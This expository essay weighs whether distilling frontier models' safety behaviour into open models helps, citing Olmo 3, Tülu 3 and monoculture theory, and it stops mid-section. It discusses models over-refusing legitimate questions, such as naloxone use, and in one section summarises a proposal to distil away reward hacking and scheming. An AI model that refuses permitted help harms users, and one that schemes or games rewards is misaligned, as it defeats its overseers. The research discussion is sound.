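# Whether spreading frontier models' safety dispositions to open models is beneficial

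## How the behaviour of frontier models reaches open models

Large language models differ in behaviour as well as ability. For example, a model may explain how to make a poison or refuse to, and it may admit that it does not know a date or invent one. A safety disposition is a tendency of this kind held in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model writes. Much of the work on safety dispositions takes place at the few companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Customers can usually use these models only through the developer's own service.

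Open models, also called open-weight models, are those whose weights anyone can download, run and retrain. Their developers often train them on text that frontier models wrote, because this is a cheap way to teach them skills. This training may also pass on the frontier models' refusals, honesty and character, and researchers and officials disagree about whether that is desirable.

### From base model to assistant

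Developers build an assistant in two stages. They first train a base model only to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across trillions of tokens of text, most of it from the web. A base model continues whatever text it is given, so it adds more chemistry to a page that looks like a chemistry forum, and it has no settled habit of declining. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. This usually begins with supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, followed by preference tuning and reinforcement learning, which train the model on comparisons or scores of its own or other models' answers.

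The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, published the data and training costs of its Olmo 3 family of open models along with the weights, which gives an idea of how training time divides between the base model and post-training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the larger model took about 56 days to train on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 processors, with about 47 days for the base model and nine for post-training. At two dollars per processor-hour, the whole run would cost about 2.75 million dollars, excluding any research that would have lengthened the schedule.

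Post-training therefore takes relatively little computing time, and its main expense is human labour. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes curating good fine-tuning data as labour-intensive and warns that errors in the data can carry over into the model's behaviour. DeepSeek employed annotators to rewrite reasoning traces in a more natural style, had a language model rewrite further examples in the same style, and then had people check the results. It also assembled 12,000 questions on harmlessness and trained a separate model to score the answers.

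Instilling safety dispositions takes more than fluent examples. Somebody has to decide which requests the model should refuse, write refusals that are not insulting, and collect harmless requests that sound dangerous so that the model does not refuse those too. Testers then have to attack the finished model and feed what they find back into training. A rich laboratory can employ specialists in biological weapons or self-harm for this work, but a small team that has just found the money for processors probably cannot. Even ordinary benchmark testing is a burden. Ettinger and colleagues estimated that it took 10 to 20 per cent of their computing budget while they developed the recipe for their smaller model. A small team can instead collect answers from a model that already behaves well, paying only for the queries.

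### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs or judgments of another, the teacher. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, describes it as a cost-effective way to move skills from a large model to a smaller one, and many companies use it on their own products. Developers use three methods, which differ in what they require from the teacher.

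The simplest method is to train the open model, called the student, on written answers from the frontier model, called the teacher. The developer collects prompts, sends them to the teacher, saves the replies and discards the bad ones. Supervised fine-tuning then adjusts the student's weights so that each token of a saved reply becomes more probable, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Anyone with an account on the teacher's service can do this.

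A developer who can see more of the teacher's workings can also match its probabilities. At every position in a text a language model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, and these numbers hold more information than the one token that finally appears. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, use a common form of the training objective, which mixes two terms:

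$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{CE} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{KD}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{CE} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[-\log q_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{KD} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D},\; y\sim p(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log p(y\mid x) - \log q_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer and $\mathcal{D}$ the dataset of prompts with reference answers. The student, with weights $\theta$, gives answer $y$ the probability $q_\theta(y\mid x)$, and the teacher gives it $p(y\mid x)$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the examples named beneath it. The cross-entropy $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is large when the student gives the reference answer a low probability. $\mathcal{L}_{KD}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from teacher to student, which is zero when their probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The weight $\alpha$, between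 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two losses; Budathoki and colleagues chose 0.5.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a user asks for help with a burglary and an answer can open only with "Sorry" or "Sure". The teacher gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.5. The formula's KL term is then 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If the reference answer opens with "Sorry", the cross-entropy is −ln 0.5, about 0.69, and the equal mixture is about 0.53. Training reduces this figure by making "Sorry" more probable. Cross-entropy alone would move the student's probability towards 1, the KL term alone would move it to the teacher's 0.9, and the mixture moves it to 0.95. Matching probabilities therefore passes on how likely the teacher is to refuse, as well as the refusal itself.

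Services that sell access to frontier models seldom reveal the full probabilities, so this method mostly serves developers who distil their own models or openly available ones. Budathoki and colleagues, for example, used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to teach a 3-billion-parameter one. Hiding the probabilities only partly protects a teacher, because a student can learn from its written answers instead. If the answers come from the teacher itself, the average of $-\log q_\theta(y\mid x)$ equals the KL divergence plus the teacher's entropy. The student cannot change that entropy, so minimising cross-entropy on the teacher's answers has the same target as matching its probabilities, though it takes more samples. A student trained on ten replies to the burglary request, nine of them refusals, learns roughly what it would have learned from the probabilities.

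Lastly, a developer can use the teacher as a judge, in which case the student may never train on text the teacher wrote. The teacher picks the better of two answers by other models, or scores a single answer. In preference tuning, the student trains to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. In reinforcement learning, it trains to earn high scores, either directly from the judge or from a reward model, which is a smaller model trained on many rankings to score answers.

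### Four routes for a disposition

Which dispositions pass from teacher to student depends more on what the developer asked the teacher for than on which of these methods the developer used. There are four possible routes.

A developer may request safety examples on purpose, in which case it knows what it is getting and can inspect it. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues took prompts from three public safety collections, CoCoNot, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, and had DeepSeek R1 write both the reasoning and the answers. These examples make up about 90,000 of the 2.27 million used to fine-tune the smaller reasoning model, or 4 per cent. To teach Olmo 3 to use software tools, the team also had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 write 200,000 simulated sessions. It designed the prompts so that some sessions would end in a refusal because the assistant lacked the information or the tool it needed.

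A developer may also transfer a teacher model's dispositions unintentionally by training on its general answers. If the developer sends the teacher a hundred thousand real user questions about cooking, law and medicine, the answers will carry the teacher's tone and warnings, and some will be refusals. The Olmo 3 filters show how much besides skill such data can contain. The team removed responses that mentioned other model developers or claimed another model's identity, and examples whose reasoning reflected Chinese political values. They also added a few hundred prompts about what Olmo is. Such filters catch what a search can recognise, but they would miss a teacher's threshold for refusing medical questions or its readiness to agree with users, because no keyword marks these traits.

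A teacher model that serves as judge passes on its preferences without passing on its text. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that 125,000 pairs in the preference data for the non-reasoning Olmo 3 models came from a process in which GPT-4.1 picked winners and losers among the answers of 23 open models. For open-ended chat, the reinforcement learning stage used Qwen3 32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to score each answer between 0 and 1. How much the judge's own preferences affect the result depends on its instructions. Guo and colleagues print one judging prompt that tells the judge to write its own answer first, then compare the two candidates with it and weigh helpfulness, relevance, concision and, where needed, creativity. None of these criteria concerns harm or refusal, and DeepSeek trained a separate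 reward model for harmlessness. If a developer relied on such a prompt alone, whether a polite refusal counted as a helpful answer would depend on the judge's own habits.

A model can learn from comparisons between a stronger and a weaker model's answers even when imitating the stronger model no longer helps. Ettinger and colleagues found that further fine-tuning on answers from Qwen3 32B made their reasoning model worse, but training it to prefer those same answers over answers from a Qwen model about fifty times smaller improved it. They assumed that the larger model's answer was better instead of having a judge rank each pair. The training therefore favours whatever regularly distinguishes the larger model's answers from the smaller one's, which may include conduct.

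The remaining route needs no decision by the developer. Guo and colleagues say that the base model under DeepSeek-R1 trained only on web pages and e-books, with no deliberately added synthetic data. But some of the crawled pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, and they concede that the base model may have picked up knowledge from these indirectly. They did not test whether it also picked up refusals or manner. If manner does carry over, it could have passed from OpenAI's models to DeepSeek's base model through the web, and then to Olmo 3 through the safety examples that DeepSeek R1 wrote for it.

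### How common the practice is

The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report of November 2026, rests on a review of over 300 documents from China: research papers and patents, but also company disclosures, job advertisements and government texts. Reuters found that distillation from American models had moved beyond academic experiments into mainstream industrial use, with software to automate it and specialist workers to prepare the data. Three of the papers show what this looks like:

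- In November 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini and built 10,750 bilingual examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further.
- In April 2025 Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese, which they refined and scored before training smaller Qwen models.
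- In February 2026 researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several AI agents on programming problems, and used the plans to train a smaller model.

A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is appealing because a developer pays for an expensive query once and can then reuse the answer many times. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said distillation was only one cause of those developers' progress, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

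The review shows that the practice is widespread, but it doesn't give the share of models or training data involved, and it can cover only what people wrote down. The work in all three papers aimed to transfer skills and did not involve asking the American models for safety examples, so any dispositions that transferred would have done so without being requested, through answers about other things. This matters for the argument that distillation spreads safety, because the most common form of distillation may be one in which nobody is trying to transfer safety.

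Distillation is also common outside China. It is not illegal, as the same report notes, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use restrict training competing models on their outputs, and American officials and laboratories accuse some Chinese firms of doing it covertly and on an industrial scale. Olmo 3, the best-documented case outside China, was trained on outputs from both American and Chinese models. Besides using safety answers from DeepSeek R1 and rankings by GPT-4.1, the team replaced older GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answers in its data with new ones from GPT-4.1, and it took much of its reasoning about mathematics and code from Alibaba's QwQ-32B. Elon Musk testified in a California federal court that his company xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's models to train its chatbot Grok, according to Techlusive's *Elon Musk reveals xAI relied on OpenAI models “partly” to train Grok* (2026). He also called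 such use common across the industry.

### What no answer can carry

A frontier model's dispositions are only some of its safeguards. The provider usually also blocks some requests and replies with a filter, which is often a second model, monitors for suspicious patterns across many conversations, and bans accounts that break the rules. These measures run on the provider's computers, and neither the model's weights nor the teacher's answers contain them.

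A developer who queries the service sees at most the effects of the safeguards that run outside the model. If a filter blocks a request, the developer gets an error or a standard notice and will normally drop the example, so the student learns nothing about that kind of request. A developer who keeps the notices can teach the student to write similar ones. The student then has a new refusal habit in its own weights, which may fail when someone rephrases the request, and there is still no second system to check its output. Every open model has this limit, whether or not its developer used distillation. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but whoever downloads the model decides whether to run it, and there is no provider that can close a user's account.

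Supporters of spreading frontier models' dispositions argue that it gives small developers, at little expense, careful model behaviour they could not have produced alone, and that open models would often lack such behaviour otherwise. Opponents of uniformity respond that copying also spreads one laboratory's mistakes and blind spots to many models, creating a monoculture in which systems that share a source tend to fail in the same way. Others, including the Frontier Model Forum in its warning about covert distillation, argue that the student model acquires dangerous abilities without the safeguards that made them tolerable.

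## The case that spreading these dispositions is beneficial

The favourable case compares an open model that copied a frontier model's conduct with the model its developer would have released without copying. It has four premises:

1. Developers will release open models whether or not those models behave well.
2. Small developers cannot afford to produce good safety data of their own.
3. A frontier model's conduct is better than what these developers would otherwise ship.
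4. Copying that conduct costs little.

The claims about release, affordability and cost are empirical. The claim that the teacher behaves better is only partly empirical. Tests can measure how often a model helps with harmful requests, but whether the teacher refuses the right requests is a question of values. No one seems to have defended the whole argument in print. Its parts appear in technical papers and blog posts, mostly by people building models.

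Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, come closest to stating the premise about release. They argue that open reasoning models must behave safely on their own because they are already widely available without regulation or outside guardrails, and that developers cannot count on users to supply a safety instruction. This is convincing for models that large companies would publish anyway, but weaker for a model that exists only because distillation made it cheap to build, since the copied refusals then offset a risk that copying helped create.

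### What developers ship otherwise

Some open models have refused very few requests. 404 Media's *260 Million AI Company Releases Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions on Murder* describes one, released by the French company Mistral. In the accompanying blog post, Mistral presented open development as a way to fight censorship and bias, so lack of money was probably not the main reason the model refused so little. Cheap safety data would not help much with a developer who regards refusals as a defect.

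Other developers train for something other than safety. The Allen Institute published several versions of its 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, including some that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning on particular kinds of task. Latif and colleagues tested these on the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench and had Claude Haiku 4.5 label each answer as safe or unsafe. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0 per cent of the requests, and the version trained on mathematics was similar, at 35.1 per cent. The version trained on general tasks was worse, at 55.7 per cent, while the version trained to follow precise instructions was much better, at 10.3 per cent.

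With the institute's full post-training, the ordinary assistant reached 3.9 per cent and the reasoning model, whose training included the safety answers by DeepSeek R1, reached 7.6 per cent. These models differ in much besides safety data, so the gap can't all be credited to copied refusals, but it shows how far apart two open models from the same developer and base can be.

### Tülu 3

A cleaner comparison comes from Tülu 3, a family of models that the Allen Institute built in 2024 on Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) published the training data and recipe and named the proprietary models that helped write the data.

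Their fine-tuning mixture had 939,344 prompts, of which 110,983, or about 12 per cent, concerned safety. CoCoNot supplied 10,983 of these, including requests that a model should decline for various reasons and similar requests that it should answer. WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix supplied 50,000 each. The team kept existing answers if a person or a frontier model had written them. It judged the WildGuardMix answers too weak and had GPT-4o write new ones. It also removed answers that contained information about models or their developers.

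The team then trained the 8-billion-parameter model with and without the safety data. Its average score on six safety tests was 93.1 with the data and 74.7 without. Its other skills barely changed. It scored 62.1 on general knowledge with the safety data and 62.0 without, and 76.2 and 76.9 on school mathematics. This is the most useful result in the report for the favourable case, because it suggests that a developer can add refusals without weakening the model's other skills.

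The gain shrank during later training, as the scores for models of similar size show (higher is better):

| Model | Six-test average | XSTest | Do-Anything-Now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, fine-tuned without safety data | 74.7 | – | – |
| Tülu 3 8B, fine-tuned with safety data | 93.1 | 90.4 | 88.3 |
| Tülu 3 8B after preference tuning | 87.2 | 92.4 | 69.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B, final model | 85.5 | 93.3 | 62.0 |
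| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 92.7 | 45.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 75.0 | 91.8 | 61.7 |
| Ministral 8B Instruct | 56.2 | 85.6 | 16.0 |

Do-Anything-Now consists of harmful requests wrapped in a well-known kind of jailbreak that tells the model to play a character with no rules. Resistance to it fell by 26 points between fine-tuning and the final model. It may have fallen because GPT-4o judged the answers for preference tuning on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness, none of which concerns harm. Lambert and colleagues did not test this explanation. Even so, the final model scored 85.5, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-4o mini at 84.9.

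Over-refusal is harder to judge from these figures because the XSTest score combines 200 unsafe prompts with 250 safe ones that merely sound dangerous. The fine-tuned model's score of 90.4 means it made about 43 mistakes, so it refused at most about 17 per cent of the safe prompts. The final model refused at most about 12 per cent. Lambert and colleagues say that contrasting pairs like those in CoCoNot helped to prevent over-refusal, but they give no XSTest score for the model without safety data. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), which introduced WildJailbreak, reports the two kinds of error separately. After fine-tuning on that collection, an older 7-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model complied with 1.7 per cent of disguised harmful requests and refused 1.6 per cent of harmless ones written to look similar.

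Those results are probably too optimistic, because the test requests came from the same collection as the training data. The Tülu 3 average has a similar weakness. Two of its six tests belong to the same families of data as the training examples, although the team removed overlapping prompts. The team also didn't hold back any safety test for the final evaluation.

The independent audit by Latif and colleagues suggests that the pattern holds for Tülu's successor. The ordinary Olmo 3 assistant gave unsafe answers to 3.0 per cent of SORRY-Bench requests after supervised fine-tuning, more after preference tuning, and 3.9 per cent at the end of training. On AILuminate, another set of harmful requests, it gave unsafe answers to 4.8 per cent after fine-tuning and 9.8 per cent at the end of training, compared with 35.4 per cent for the base model.

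The second family used different teacher models from the first, and used them earlier in training. Ettinger and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's o4-mini write reasoning examples for a late stage of base-model training, before post-training. The examples improved the model's performance in mathematics and code, as intended.

### Borrowing the principles instead of the answers

Hugging Face, which hosts most open models, describes a cheaper experiment in *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024). The company used constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which a model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer against a written principle, and then rewrites it. Hugging Face took the principles from an example constitution Anthropic had published, and the prompts from Anthropic's collection of attempts to provoke bad behaviour. It chose Mistral 7B Instruct to do the criticising, partly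 because that model had few guardrails of its own.

The team split about 42,600 prompts in half. It trained a Mistral base model to give the revised answers on one half and to prefer them over the original answers on the other. It mixed in ordinary helpful conversations to keep the model useful, and scores on a general chat benchmark rose slightly, from about 6.25 to 6.38 in one comparison.

The resulting model avoided undesirable content on all ten harmful test prompts, while a baseline without this training did so on five. Under a Do-Anything-Now jailbreak, the model avoided it on five of ten and the baseline on one. Ten prompts are far too few for a reliable rate. The team called this part of the evaluation "vibes based" and did not measure over-refusal.

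The experiment also shows the limits of a weak teacher. The team reports that self-criticism sometimes missed answers that conflicted with the principles. The method needed a carefully written instruction, worked examples or clean-up of the answers afterwards, especially with small models. The team made a second dataset, with refusals in the sarcastic style of xAI's Grok. One answer scolded a would-be shoplifter and then advised that "it's better to do it at night when there's less people around." A stronger teacher would presumably make fewer such errors, which is an argument for copying frontier models' answers as well as their published principles.

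Amateurs soon reused the recipe. In *Training a Constitutional AI model using Hugging Face*, a course project, Moodley and Kapros (2025) tried alternative constitutions, working four or five hours a week for a month. The experiment in *Contextual Constitutional AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used 3,000 provocative prompts for each of the two training stages.

Latif and colleagues have since cut the number of training prompts to 30. In each round their method makes 30 slightly altered copies of the model by adding random noise to its weights, and lets every copy answer the prompts. Claude Opus 4.8 grades the answers, and the method moves the weights towards the copies that scored well, while a penalty keeps them close to where they started. For a harmful request the reward is

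$$r = 0.75\,\frac{5-g_{\text{ans}}}{4} + 0.25\,\frac{5-g_{\text{tr}}}{4}$$

where $g_{\text{ans}}$ and $g_{\text{tr}}$ grade the harm in the final answer and in the visible reasoning, from 1 (none) to 5 (complete help). A model that refuses but gives moderate help in its reasoning, with grades of 1 and 3, earns 0.875. For a harmless request the reward depends only on how helpful the answer is, so a refusal earns nothing. This guards against over-refusal.

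The method made VibeThinker-3B, a small open reasoning model, safer while largely preserving its mathematical ability. But Claude Opus 4.8 also graded the final evaluation, so part of the safety gain may reflect that model's preferences. Latif and colleagues acknowledge that the result has not been independently confirmed. If it holds, a developer can transfer a frontier model's judgment to an open model with a tiny dataset, without training on any text the frontier model wrote.

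### What copying costs

None of these projects gives a price per safety example, whether written by people or by models. Lambert and colleagues call synthetic data cheaper to obtain than human-written data, and Hugging Face contrasts its method with "expensive human feedback", but neither gives figures. Assuming a person needed five minutes to write each of Tülu 3's 110,983 safety answers, the work would take about 9,250 hours, or about five years for one full-time writer. This estimate excludes the time specialists would need to check answers on dangerous subjects.

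Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model on its whole training mixture took 32 processors six hours. That would cost about 384 dollars in computing at two dollars per processor-hour, the price that Ettinger and colleagues assumed for Olmo 3. The 70-billion-parameter model took 64 processors 50 hours, which would cost about 6,400 dollars at the same price. Small developers can also avoid paying for a teacher model's answers, because the Allen Institute has published its datasets with the answers included.

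Generating such data from scratch at scale is still expensive. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, *Tülu 3*'s first author, says that the synthetic data for Olmo 3 used millions of processor-hours on an American government supercomputer and donated cloud credits, the equivalent of which his team could not have paid for. Most of that data served other purposes, since safety examples were only 4 per cent of the smaller reasoning model's fine-tuning set. He also warns that a particular teacher's answers sometimes make a student worse for reasons that are hard to predict. Copying safety data is therefore cheap mainly for developers who reuse what a better-funded group has already made and tested.

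### Whether a copy can be cleaner than the original

*AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, by the American AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes an argument that would strengthen the favourable case if it applied here. The argument concerns a developer that suspects its own powerful model has hidden faults. For example, the model may have learned reward hacking (earning high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring), and this may have grown into scheming (behaving well while secretly pursuing other aims).

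The proposed remedy starts from a weaker model that the developer trusts and trains it to imitate the strong one. The original training could not avoid the flawed tasks, because the strong model needed them to become capable. Once the strong model exists, it can demonstrate its skills on any tasks, so the developer can choose tasks where it behaves well and filter out the remaining bad examples. If the faults came from the original tasks and the skills do not depend on those faults, the weaker model may learn the skills without them. The developer could keep selected knowledge out of the weaker model in the same way, such as detailed knowledge of how AI systems work.

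Redwood Research rates the idea as mildly to moderately promising and describes three ways it could fail. Some bad examples may be too subtle for the filters to catch. Even examples without visible faults may carry enough information about the teacher for the student to develop the same inner structure, including its faults. The faults may also have a cause that distillation would not remove, such as a general tendency of capable models to become schemers under this kind of training.

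Redwood Research's argument covers only part of the practice at issue, because it concerns a developer who controls both models and can generate and inspect a very large number of examples. An outside developer has a smaller budget and does not know which training tasks caused the teacher's faults, so it knows less about what to filter. But it can also choose which answers to train on. A team that takes only refusals and harmless explanations from a teacher has less exposure to whatever the teacher does wrong in long autonomous tasks. Whether this is enough depends on how much of the teacher's character the student picks up from unrelated text.

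### The providers' terms

Copying from a proprietary model may break the provider's terms of use. Lambert says American academics and open-model builders worried about this in 2022 and 2023, but the worry faded later in 2024 because providers had taken no action against smaller builders. This tolerance makes copying low-risk in practice, but small developers cannot rely on it. A careful university team is more likely to obey the terms than a company using false accounts, so strict terms may deter the developers who would use the data best.

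The same post reviews Anthropic's accusation that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, made over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's list of what they targeted is mostly skills such as coding, tool use and reasoning, and does not include refusals. The one item about conduct is that DeepSeek allegedly used Claude to write "censorship-safe" alternatives to politically sensitive queries. Developers who copy on this scale evidently choose which dispositions they want, so not all distillation should count as a benefit to safety.

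Providers' terms are a smaller obstacle to copying safety behaviour, which is the copying this case depends on. The safety answers used to train Olmo 3's reasoning model came from DeepSeek R1, whose weights anyone can run without an account, and Hugging Face needed only a published constitution and another open model. A provider that wanted open models to refuse more dangerous requests could also exempt safety examples from its terms, at little risk to its business.

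### Whether developers would do the work themselves

If developers would train their models to behave well anyway, copying merely saves them money. Large companies can clearly do this training themselves. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team ran reinforcement learning for safety on its own 4-billion-parameter model. The model wrote eight answers to each harmful prompt, and the company's own safety classifier supplied the reward. The team checked the result with a larger Qwen model and the Allen Institute's WildGuard instead of that classifier. Alibaba took no answers from an American model, although the prompts came from WildJailbreak, an American dataset.

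Developers that can do safety training may still release models that don't benefit from it. In the audit by Latif and colleagues, the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, gave unsafe final answers to 47.1 per cent of harmful requests with its reasoning mode off, and the 4-billion-parameter model did so for 16.4 per cent.

Among smaller developers, the evidence favours copying frontier models' safety dispositions. Lambert and colleagues compared Tülu 3, their fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model, with two models that other research groups had built on Llama 3 models for general helpfulness or reasoning. Tülu 3 averaged 93.1 on six safety tests, while RLHFlow SFT V2 averaged 43.5 and MAmmoTH2 averaged 47.8. The groups that built the other two had the money and skill to post-train a model but apparently did little about safety, either because it was not their goal or because they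 had no easy way to do it. Ready-made safety data helps only in the second case.

Copying frontier models' safety dispositions is most useful to small teams that want their models to behave well but lack the staff to work on it. It does little for Alibaba or for developers who object to refusals on principle. It also reduces misuse less than the average scores suggest, because someone who wants harmful help can look for the weakest model available. The benefit is clearer for ordinary users, such as pupils using a tutoring program that a small company built on an open model. They did not choose the model and would not think to test it.

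## The case that it entrenches one laboratory's mistakes

Ordinary users are also unlikely to notice when a model's copied behaviour is wrong. Suppose a frontier model refuses to explain how to use naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses, because its training taught it to avoid questions about opioids. Its developer has not noticed the problem.

Every laboratory's models probably have some mistaken refusals, since a laboratory can correct only the mistakes it finds. Other developers who train on a model's answers may pick up such a refusal and release it in their own models. A user who gets no answer from one model will often ask another, and a regulator who wonders whether a refusal is reasonable will look at how other companies' models respond. If those models learned the refusal from the first, their agreement looks like independent confirmation but isn't. Later developers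 then train on text from all of these models, so the refusal becomes more common in the data and harder to remove.

The argument fails if student models do not pick up their teachers' faults, and experiments can test whether they do. Its other steps depend on how monoculture works, which economists and computer scientists have studied with mathematical models.

### A better tool that leaves everyone worse off

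The term "monoculture" comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole harvest if every field holds the same crop, so the usual worry is about sudden shocks. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared tool can also do harm in ordinary conditions, even when it is more accurate than its users' own judgement.

In the model, firms hire from the same pool of candidates. Each candidate has the same value to every firm, but no firm knows that value. A firm can rank the candidates itself or use a ranking program that gives every customer the same list. The firms then hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available.

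A simplified case with invented numbers shows how this goes wrong. Two firms each hire one person from a large pool. One outstanding candidate is worth 100 to either firm, and the others are worth nothing. A firm that judges for itself puts the outstanding candidate first 50 per cent of the time, while the program does so 70 per cent of the time. A list that does not put this candidate first ranks them too low to be hired. The firms can expect these values on average:

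| | Firm B judges for itself | Firm B uses the program |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A judges for itself | A 37.5, B 37.5 | A 32.5, B 52.5 |
| Firm A uses the program | A 52.5, B 32.5 | A 35, B 35 |

For example, if only A uses the program, A gets the outstanding candidate 70 per cent of the time when it hires first. When it hires second, B has taken that candidate half the time, so A's chance falls to 35 per cent. The average is 52.5 per cent.

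Firm A does better with the program whatever firm B does. It gets 52.5 instead of 37.5 if B judges for itself, and 35 instead of 32.5 if B uses the program. The same is true of B, so both use the program and get 35 each, although they would have got 37.5 each by judging for themselves. This is because two separate judgements find the outstanding candidate 75 per cent of the time, while one shared judgement finds them only 70 per cent of the time. The total is highest, at 85, when exactly one firm uses the program.

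Kleinberg and Raghavan's general proof relies on the same tension. If the program were only as accurate as a firm's own judgement, the firm hiring second would do better using its own, because an independent ranking might pick out someone the first firm missed. If the program were almost perfect, every firm would want it. At some accuracy in between, a firm whose rival uses the program does equally well with the program or its own judgement. Either way, it does worse than if both firms had judged for themselves, because the rival's more accurate choice leaves it weaker candidates. If the program is slightly more accurate than that, both firms prefer to use it, but both are still worse off than if neither did.

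The losses in their examples are modest. With three firms and four candidates, each firm gets about 0.551 with the shared program and 0.552 without it. In another example the loss is about 4 per cent. In one standard model of ranking, sharing makes no difference.

Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, put a limit on the loss in a more general version of the model. (This is Robert Kleinberg; Jon Kleinberg wrote the 2021 paper.) When firms choose their advice selfishly, the total value of the people they hire is at least half of what the best arrangement would achieve. This guarantee assumes that, for any two candidates, the advice is at least as likely to put them in the right order as in the wrong one. If the advice is biased, so that the right order is only $1-\delta$ times as likely as the wrong one, the best arrangement can be better by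 a factor of up to

$$1 + \frac{1}{(1-\delta)^2}$$

With $\delta = 0.5$, when the wrong order can be twice as likely as the right one, the factor is 5. With no limit on the bias, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms. This part of the theory supports the critics most, because an unnoticed fault in a model's training is a bias. The model in the naloxone example gets that question wrong every time, so asking it again does not help.

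### What carries over to language models

The hiring model assumes that everyone who uses the tool gets the same output. This is roughly true of language models, even though users word their questions differently. Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, tested this with Scattergories, a word game in which players name, say, a fish beginning with S and score only if nobody else gives the same answer. He found that rewording the prompt changed a model's answers little, but switching to another model could change them a lot. A player whose rival uses ChatGPT therefore has reason to use a different chatbot, but switching would help less if that chatbot had learned from ChatGPT.

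The assumption that users' own judgements are independent is weaker, because most developers train on much the same web text. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the output of Llama, Vicuna and ChatGPT-4 is less varied than their training data, by similar amounts and in similar directions. Vicuna's developers trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, but Meta built Llama separately, so copying cannot fully explain the similarity.

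The assumption that users compete for a limited prize usually doesn't hold. One person learning to use naloxone doesn't stop anyone else from learning. The 2021 result may apply when models help people pick investments or job applicants, but it has little bearing on ordinary questions and answers.

Ordinary users lose the ability to check one model against another. Suppose a frontier model answers 5 per cent of questions wrongly and an open model answers 10 per cent wrongly, with independent errors. Both will be wrong on 0.5 per cent of questions. If the open model's developer copies the frontier model perfectly, errors included, the open model's error rate falls to 5 per cent, but both models are then wrong on the same 5 per cent of questions, ten times as many. Users who consult only the open model get more accurate answers, but those who compare the two can rely less on agreement as a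 sign of truth. Real copies are imperfect, so the size of the loss depends on how often the models err together.

Monoculture may also keep people from discovering a better approach. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) defend monoculture against most objections but consider this one perhaps the most compelling. In their model, people arrive one at a time and choose between two options, always taking the one with the better record so far. If the better option has an unlucky start and everyone sees the same record, people stop choosing it and nobody learns that it was better. If separate groups keep separate records, they are unlikely all to have the same bad luck. Hedden and Raghavan proved that, over a long enough period, a single shared record fails to identify the better option more often than separate records do.

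The options could be refusing or explaining when users ask about overdoses. If every model refuses, nobody finds out whether explaining would have caused harm. Hedden and Raghavan add that a small minority who take risks can produce enough evidence for everyone. Among developers of open models, that minority includes those who object to refusals, such as Mistral. But their models provide evidence only if someone measures what happens to the models' users.

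Hedden and Raghavan also reply to the worry that a single hiring algorithm would shut the same people out of every job. They point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without work however many algorithms employers use. They concede that this reply does not apply to film awards, since every jury could honour the same actor. Refusals are more like film awards than jobs, because every model could refuse the same person, such as a nurse with a legitimate but unusual need to ask about lethal doses.

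### Why a mistake may persist

A mistake that spreads widely does less harm if developers soon correct it. *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, by the research organisation Forethought, argues that today's choices about how models behave will strongly influence much more capable models later. It focuses on the documents in which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic set out how their models should behave. These documents apply to current models, and both companies expect to revise them, but Forethought gives four reasons why the behaviour they describe may last anyway.

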